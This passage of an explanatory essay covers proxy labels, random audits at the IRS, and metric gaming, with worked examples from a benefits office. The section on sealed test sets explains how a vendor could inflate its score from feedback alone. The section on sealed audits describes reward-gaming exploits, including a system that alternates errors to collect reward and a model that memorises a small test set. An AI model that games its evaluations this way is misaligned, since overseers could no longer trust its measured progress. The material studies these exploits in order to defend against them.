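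Zanger-Tishler's supplementary materials contain formulas for a simplified world in which every variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose policing and offending each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, past and future offending have a correlation of 0.4, and the neighbourhood has no effect on offending. For people with equal arrest records, the covariance between neighbourhood and future arrests is 0.31, while the covariance between neighbourhood and future offending is −0.064. The signs are opposite, and the mean squared errors come out as follows:

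| Features in the model | Error on future arrests | Error on future offending |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 1. Adding the neighbourhood clearly improves the model's predictions of arrests but makes its predictions of offending worse than using that average. A developer who has only arrest data would see only the improvement in the first column.

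The opposite-sign rule is stricter than necessary. The same theorem implies that, in the linear case, a feature does harm when its covariance with the true outcome is less than half its covariance with the label.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted new arrests from age and the number of past arrests. A second also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The researchers had no record of who offended again, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. The model without the district predicted offending better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record, and worse when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. The arrest records don't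 show which assumption is right, so the study doesn't establish that real risk scores should leave out location.

The evidence from health care is stronger, because later diagnoses measure need more directly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used artificial patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which imitate the real ones to protect privacy. They kept future costs as the label and compared a model that had 150 features, including past costs, age, sex and race, with one that had only the 128 describing current health. The smaller model identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year and selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. A hospital that can't obtain a better label may therefore be able to improve its choices by removing some inputs.

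More data do help if the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features. To apply the criterion, an auditor has to check whether each feature affects the target or only how people record it. In the earlier example of Universal Credit's wage rule, a claimant's payday affects only what officers record.

### Using one proxy to test another

All these methods use a substitute for the target. Obermeyer and colleagues counted chronic conditions, which appear in the records only if a doctor diagnosed them. Coston's test needs a permissible outcome, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate crime. A manufacturer could blame any bad result on the substitute instead of the label.

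This objection is serious for any claim that a label is right but weaker for a claim that a label is wrong, because we can still use a flawed measure as evidence against another if we know the direction of its errors. If Black patients had less access to care, doctors probably missed more of their illnesses. The true difference in health at equal scores would then be larger than the recorded difference of one condition, which would strengthen the evidence against the cost label.

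Agreement between two measures is less informative than disagreement, because both may have the same weakness. For example, two risk scores may both count arrests. Coston and colleagues compare face validity, meaning whether a measure looks plausible, to a hypothesis that an analyst can reject but never confirm.

An auditor can report that the cost label understates the needs of Black patients, but cannot conclude that a count of chronic conditions measures need correctly. The count gives heart failure the same weight as well-controlled high blood pressure and leaves out undiagnosed illnesses.

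## Where can an auditor find evidence that the system has not shaped?

Obermeyer and colleagues could test the cost label because the hospital had blood tests and diagnoses for patients at every score, including those it never considered for extra care. The benefits office has no comparable records for the 19,000 claims that nobody checks. Appeals would not provide them, because they come only from people who decide to appeal. But the office could check a random sample of claims. Neither the model nor an officer with a target can influence which claims are selected, so the sample represents all claims, including those everyone assumed were fine.

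### Random audits at the US tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a programme of this kind, the National Research Program, which groups taxpayers by income and the credits they claim, then draws about 15,000 returns a year at random from these groups. Examiners go through these returns almost line by line. In its other audits, called operational audits, the IRS picks returns where it expects to find unpaid tax, and examiners usually look at only a few issues. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith et al., 2024) reports that randomly selected returns made up about 2% of audited returns for tax year 2014.

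*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS uses the results of random audits to estimate the tax gap (the difference between what people owe and what they pay) and to train a scoring system that helps choose returns for operational audits. The IRS doesn't use the results of operational audits for either purpose, so a group that it audits heavily doesn't get higher scores just because examiners looked there more often.

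### How the objective affected who faced an audit

Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to investigate a disparity that they could not explain from the operational audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, and compared their estimates with self-reported race for some taxpayers. In data on 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, they found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the difference arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers.

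One possible explanation was that Black claimants owed more unpaid tax. Operational audits can't test this, because they include only people the agency already suspected. Elzayn and colleagues turned to nearly 72,000 random audits and used those of credit claimants to simulate different ways of choosing whom to audit. They trained one model to predict how much tax a claimant had underreported in total, and another to predict only how much the claimant had overclaimed in certain credits. Each model then selected 1.45% of claimants, the share that the IRS actually audited:

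| How the returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreporting per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits, tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not comparable |
| Model predicting overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Model predicting total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

Changing the objective reversed the disparity. The largest sums came from people who underreported business income and so seemed poor enough for the credit, and few of them were Black. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim, which lead to overclaimed credits. A manager who counted only overclaimed credits would have judged the less productive model better, because its selections averaged $5,144 in overclaims, compared with $2,174 for the other model.

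Public documents describe the IRS's main programme for these audits as a search for people who don't qualify for credits, and the simulated audit rates for that objective are close to the real ones. The agency also had a practical reason to prefer this objective, because examiners can often check a claimed child by post, while audits of business income cost more. The simulation can't prove how the IRS's algorithm works, because the agency keeps its selection method confidential.

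### What 456 random checks would cost

The benefits office could estimate its overall error rate in the same way. To estimate a proportion p to within a margin e at 95% confidence, it needs a random sample of about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

If the office expects overpayments in 5% of all claims and wants its estimate to be within 2 percentage points, it needs n = 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0004, or about 456, random checks. It has enough officers for only 1,000 checks a year, so the random checks would have to replace checks of the 456 lowest-scoring claims on the model's list. Suppose 15% of those claims would have turned out to be overpaid, compared with 30% of the whole list. The office would miss about 68 overpayments on the list and find about 23 through the random checks, a net loss of about 46 a year.

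In return, the office would learn that its 20,000 claims contain roughly 1,000 overpayments, and probably between 600 and 1,400. The manager could then tell the board what share of overpayments the office finds, which no number of targeted checks can show. Narrowing the margin to 1 percentage point would take about 1,825 checks, nearly twice what the office can do. With 456 checks, the office would also probably miss an error that affects only 1 claim in 1,000.

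The board would have to stop using the overall find rate as a target, or at least exclude the random checks from it. Including them would lower the rate from 30% to about 25%, and the manager would look worse for having collected the evidence.

### Finding errors and estimating them together

The office would check the 544 claims at the top of the list anyway, so it could draw its random sample from the other 19,456. Each claim in the sample then stands for 19,456 / 456 = 42.7 claims. If officers find 232 overpayments at the top of the list and 18 in the sample, the estimated total is

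232 + 18 × 42.7 = 1,000

with a margin of about 350 instead of 400. This is a simple case of Horvitz–Thompson estimation, which weights each checked case by one divided by its chance of selection. The estimate is unbiased even if some claims were much more likely to be checked than others, as long as every claim had some chance and the office knows what it was.

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, tested whether tax audits could serve both purposes. They treated random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a complete population, because examiners had established the correct tax for each return. Each method could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and learned the results a year later. The researchers' own method, adaptive bin sampling, sorts returns into groups by predicted underreporting and draws more often from the high-risk groups, but leaves every return a chance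 of selection. They ran each method on 20 overlapping subsets of the data:

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias in the estimated average | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that changed the tax by less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
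| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive bin sampling found over three times as much tax as random audits, and its estimates had almost no bias but varied widely. Its typical error, combining bias and variation, was about 25%, compared with 19% for the method that always chose the highest predictions and 10% for the one that included some random audits. An official who needed a single estimate might reasonably prefer the biased methods. But the researchers could measure the bias only because they already knew the right answer. A real agency wouldn't know how large the bias was or whether it had grown, and more audits of the same kind might not reduce it. Henderson and colleagues therefore consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public uses.

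### What random audits miss, and what staff cuts may do to them

A random draw removes the influence of earlier decisions on which cases get a label, but it doesn't make the label correct. GAO reported in 2024 that the IRS adjusts its results for underreporting that examiners fail to detect, which raises the estimate for individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion. The adjustment makes up almost half of the final figure, and the IRS had not investigated what causes it. If examiners tend to miss a certain kind of income, the scoring system will miss it too, because it is trained on the same audits.

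GAO also reported that the IRS was piloting AI models to choose returns for the research programme and had not finished documenting the models. Choosing returns this way could make the sample more efficient, as in Henderson and colleagues' simulation. But if the agency can't reconstruct each return's chance of selection, it can't weight the results correctly.

The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) cites an inspector general's finding that the IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. The agency began about 30% fewer audits of individuals, and revenue from audits fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion. Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* describes the agency's research programme as still in place, but these figures don't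 show how many random audits remain.

Random audits would be especially useful now because they would show whether underreporting had increased. If people expect fewer audits and so cheat more, each remaining operational audit will tend to find more unpaid tax, and a manager could present that higher yield as better targeting.

### Letting refused cases through

A random check can reveal an outcome that already exists, but if a system's decision prevents the outcome, somebody has to reverse the decision in a few cases to find out what would have happened. For example, Michael Manapat, who worked on fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, explained in a 2015 talk how the company could let through a small random share of the payments that its model would otherwise block.

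Suppose the model flags 1,000 payments as fraudulent. The company blocks 950 and allows 50 chosen at random, of which 40 turn out to be fraud. It can then estimate that 800 of the 1,000 were fraudulent and 200 were honest. If it had blocked them all, its data would not have shown these 200 mistakes, but allowing the 50 lets 40 fraudulent payments through. Manapat also suggested making approval less likely as the score rises, so that the most suspicious payments almost never go through, and weighting the results to correct for this.

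Random approval can hurt people. A payment company can cover the loss from a small fraud, but a court that released a random selection of defendants it considered dangerous would endanger people who never agreed to take part and could not be fully compensated. A better estimate doesn't justify that risk. The court can still compare lenient and strict judges, or have outsiders review a random sample of its decisions without changing them.

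An organisation can often run an experiment that gives randomly chosen people more help than they would otherwise get. An insurer that stops paying for rehabilitation on a predicted day could instead pay for 1 in every 50 patients to stay as long as the treating doctor recommends. It would then see, for example, stays of 22 days where its model predicted 17, and it would bear most of the experiment's cost itself. Patients could still stay too long if the nursing home profits from extra days, so the insurer would also need information on their recovery.

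Random checks can do harm too. Elzayn and colleagues note that the IRS typically freezes a low-income taxpayer's refund during an audit, and that audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they qualify for. At the benefits office, about 433 of the 456 randomly chosen claimants would not have been overpaid. But targeted checks also burden people who did nothing wrong, so the total number of fruitless checks would rise only from 700 to 746. The office could reduce the burden by continuing to pay people during a check, and could make some of them better off by correcting underpayments.

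### Why a sealed test set wears out

A developer who wants independent evidence about a model can keep a sealed test set, a collection of cases whose outcomes the model's builders never see. The builders submit predictions and receive only a score. This avoids the problem with the coding benchmarks whose answers were on the public internet, but the builders can gradually infer the answers from their scores.

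Suppose a sealed test set contains 1,000 claims, half of them with an overpayment. A vendor with no useful model submits 101 sets of random guesses and receives the accuracy of each. The vendor reverses every guess in any set that scores below 50%, which raises the average accuracy to about 51.3%, and then takes a majority vote of the 101 sets on each claim. The combined predictions score about 60% on the test set but would still score 50% on new claims. With 401 sets, the test score would be about 69%. Developers who keep whichever changes raise their score do something similar without meaning to cheat.

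Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a way to reuse a sealed test set in *The reusable holdout* (2015). Developers submit each question to a program that compares the answer on their training data with the answer on the sealed data. If the two are close, the program returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing new about the sealed cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the sealed answer with some random noise added. Developers can then check many more questions against the test set, but it still becomes unreliable after enough large disagreements.

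### The June 2026 result on sealed audits

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, consider a system that earns a reward whenever its error on a sealed audit falls and loses the same amount whenever it rises. If E₀ is the error at the start and Eₜ the error after step t, the total reward after t steps is

(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (Eₜ₋₁ − Eₜ) = E₀ − Eₜ

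because every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The system can't collect reward without a real fall in the audit error. If the error goes from 0.50 to 0.40, up to 0.45 and down to 0.35, the rewards are 0.10, −0.05 and 0.10, which add up to the true improvement of 0.15.

This result holds only if rises in error reduce the system's reward. If the system received only the positive rewards, it could alternate between errors of 0.40 and 0.45 forever and earn 0.05 each time the error fell. The audit must also use the same distribution of cases throughout, and the system must have no control over them. In one of Mittal and Gupta's experiments, progress on data that the system had chosen for itself overstated progress on the sealed audit by a factor of about 40.

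A real audit also has a limited number of cases, so the measured error differs from the error across all possible cases. If the difference is never more than Δ for any model the developer could reach, then

measured improvement ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

For a fixed list of N models and an error between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives a Δ of at most √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of sealed cases and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 50 models, 1,000 cases and δ = 5%, the measured improvement could exceed the true one by up to 2Δ, or about 12 percentage points; with 10,000 cases, by up to about 4. The bound holds however often the developer looks at the scores, as long as it chooses only among those 50 models.

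The last condition excludes much of modern AI, since a large neural network can often memorise a small test set. When Mittal and Gupta let a model train directly on a reusable set of 24 cases, it appeared to improve by 2.39, while its performance on fresh cases got worse by 1.50. In another experiment, an attacker who saw only scores pushed the apparent gain past the theoretical limit in all 20 runs. Four defences each kept the gain below the limit: rounding the scores, drawing a fresh subset for each score, reporting only clear new records, and releasing a single final score.

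The study is a preprint, and its experiments used small coloured-grid puzzles. More basically, the guarantee covers only improvement on the audit's own labels. If the benefits office sealed 1,000 claims together with its officers' entries, a model could make real progress at predicting the officers' mistakes. The sealed claims would therefore need labels from people who had no target for finds.

### Signs of gaming in the records

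Even without new checks, an auditor can look in existing records for changes that are hard to explain without the target. The simplest is a jump in a metric on the day it became a target. Suppose the office had a find rate of 20% across 1,000 checks last year, gave its officers a target for that rate on 1 April, and had a rate of 27% across 250 checks in the next three months. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same rate after one month, with only 83 checks, would have been weak evidence. After finding such a jump, the auditor would look for other changes on that date, such as a new version of the model, and compare the kinds of overpayment that officers recorded before and after.

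Bunching is a pile-up of cases just on the rewarded side of a threshold. If officers get credit only for overpayments of £50 or more, and last year's records contain 20 overpayments between £40 and £49.99 and 18 between £50 and £59.99, an auditor would expect similar numbers this year. If there are now 5 and 33, about 15 may have moved across the line. Rechecking the 33 files would show whether officers had inflated the amounts or looked harder for another few pounds. At naviHealth, an auditor with the tool's data could count the patients who left on exactly the predicted day, both before and after the company set its 3% target. A new peak on that day would be good evidence that the target changed discharges, though not that the patients left too early.

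Bunching can occur even when records are accurate. *Building less-flawed metrics* repeats Steven Shorrock's example of limits on airline crews' working hours. Airlines began to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, so a rule meant to prevent overwork may have increased some crews' hours.

An auditor can also compare the metric with a measure that nobody is paid to improve. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026, Issues in Science and Technology) uses the case to show how a company can adapt to a test instead of to the purpose of the regulation. Measuring the same cars on the road could reveal this when the test results alone could not. For AI benchmarks, the essay recommends watching for scores that suddenly approach the maximum, top systems whose scores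 become nearly identical, and gains that don't show up in actual use.

All of these signs can have innocent causes, and careful cheating may leave none of them. For example, an officer who gradually loosens his definition of an overpayment produces no jump. The signs are most useful for deciding which files to recheck.

### Making a metric harder to game

It would be better to design metrics that are harder to game in the first place. Manheim discusses several ways to do this in *Building less-flawed metrics*. At the benefits office, four of them could look like this:

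| Strategy | At the benefits office | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Officers know the goal is correct payment, but not which measure counts | People work out the measure after a few rounds of rewards |
| Randomisation | A draw at the end of the year sets the weight of each measure | Rewards depend partly on luck |
| Diversification | Managers also count underpayments and the results of rechecks | More measures are harder to understand and more expensive to collect |
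| Choosing the measure afterwards | An outsider picks from a published list once the year is over | Feedback comes late, and the outsider may have favourites |

If the office had four measures and drew one at random each December, an officer who inflated the find rate all year would have only a one-in-four chance of benefiting. The draw would also remove the suspicion that someone chose the measure to suit a friend. But random weights won't match the importance of each measure, and officers may put in less effort if they don't know what will count.

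Manheim's example of diversification is a school that adds tests in more subjects. The added tests discourage the school from neglecting science, but don't help if students cheat on all the tests. He also suggests limiting how much anyone can gain from a metric, for instance by paying a fixed bonus above a certain level, and sometimes not measuring at all. A fixed bonus removes the reason to push the find rate above that level, but results may bunch there.

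### Secrecy and accountability

An officer who loses a bonus because of a secret measure can't show that the measure was wrong, and a claimant can't challenge a rule she hasn't seen. Secrecy can also hide bad methods from the public. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, and the public inventory could leave out 65 of them because they were too sensitive or were exempt research projects.

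Security specialists have argued about a similar problem for more than a century. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a system's design can make an attack harder. They object to relying on secrecy because the owners may feel safe while outsiders cannot find and report the flaws. Manheim points out that secrecy about a metric also fades with use. He considers it most suitable for a measure that an organisation uses once and then replaces, like the questions in an exam.

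Random checks need very little secrecy. The benefits office can publish the sample size, the sampling method and the rules for checking a claim, and keep only the selected claims secret until officers have made their original decisions. Knowing the method would not help an officer predict which of his files a colleague will reopen. If some details have to stay confidential, as with tax audits, an outside researcher can examine them under restrictions. The IRS gave Elzayn and colleagues information about its selection methods that they could not publish, but they could publish the audit rates.

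Using the hidden measure to check whether the find rate is still informative is easier to defend than using it to discipline an officer. An officer facing discipline should be able to see the evidence and respond to it.

### When the reserve measure becomes a target

Suppose the board comes to prefer the random checks over other evidence. It tells the manager to cut the overall error rate from 5% to 4% and promises him a bonus for doing so. His officers now have a reason to overlook errors in the random sample, though they still have a reason to find them everywhere else. The sample is still drawn at random, but its labels are no longer independent of the people who benefit from them.

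Gasser and co-authors expect this to happen to every measure that comes under enough pressure. They propose that regulators and other oversight bodies regularly investigate whether their own metrics still track what they were meant to. Every major evaluation framework would have a sunset clause that invalidates its benchmarks unless someone revalidates them. Several evaluators with different incentives would do this work, using several measures without combining them into one score. When a metric fails, they would study how it failed before replacing it. Issues in Science and Technology describes this as governing the measurement system itself, because monitoring after deployment can become predictable too.

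The claim that every metric decays is too strong, as the earlier example of the postcode-reading machine suggests. The essay also reports no trial of sunset clauses. Even so, a sunset clause would shift the burden of proof. Most organisations keep a metric until somebody proves that it has failed, but under a sunset clause the benefits office would have to show every two years, say, that its find rate still tracks wrong payments.

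Revalidation could become a formality if the office chose who did it. An outside body could draw the 456 claims, have its own staff check them, and mix in some claims that it knows contain errors. If the checkers found 30 of 40 planted errors, their detection rate would be about 75%, and if they found 23 overpayments in the sample, the true number would probably be closer to 31. The checkers might still recognise the planted claims, or learn to look only for the kinds of error that the outside body tends to plant.
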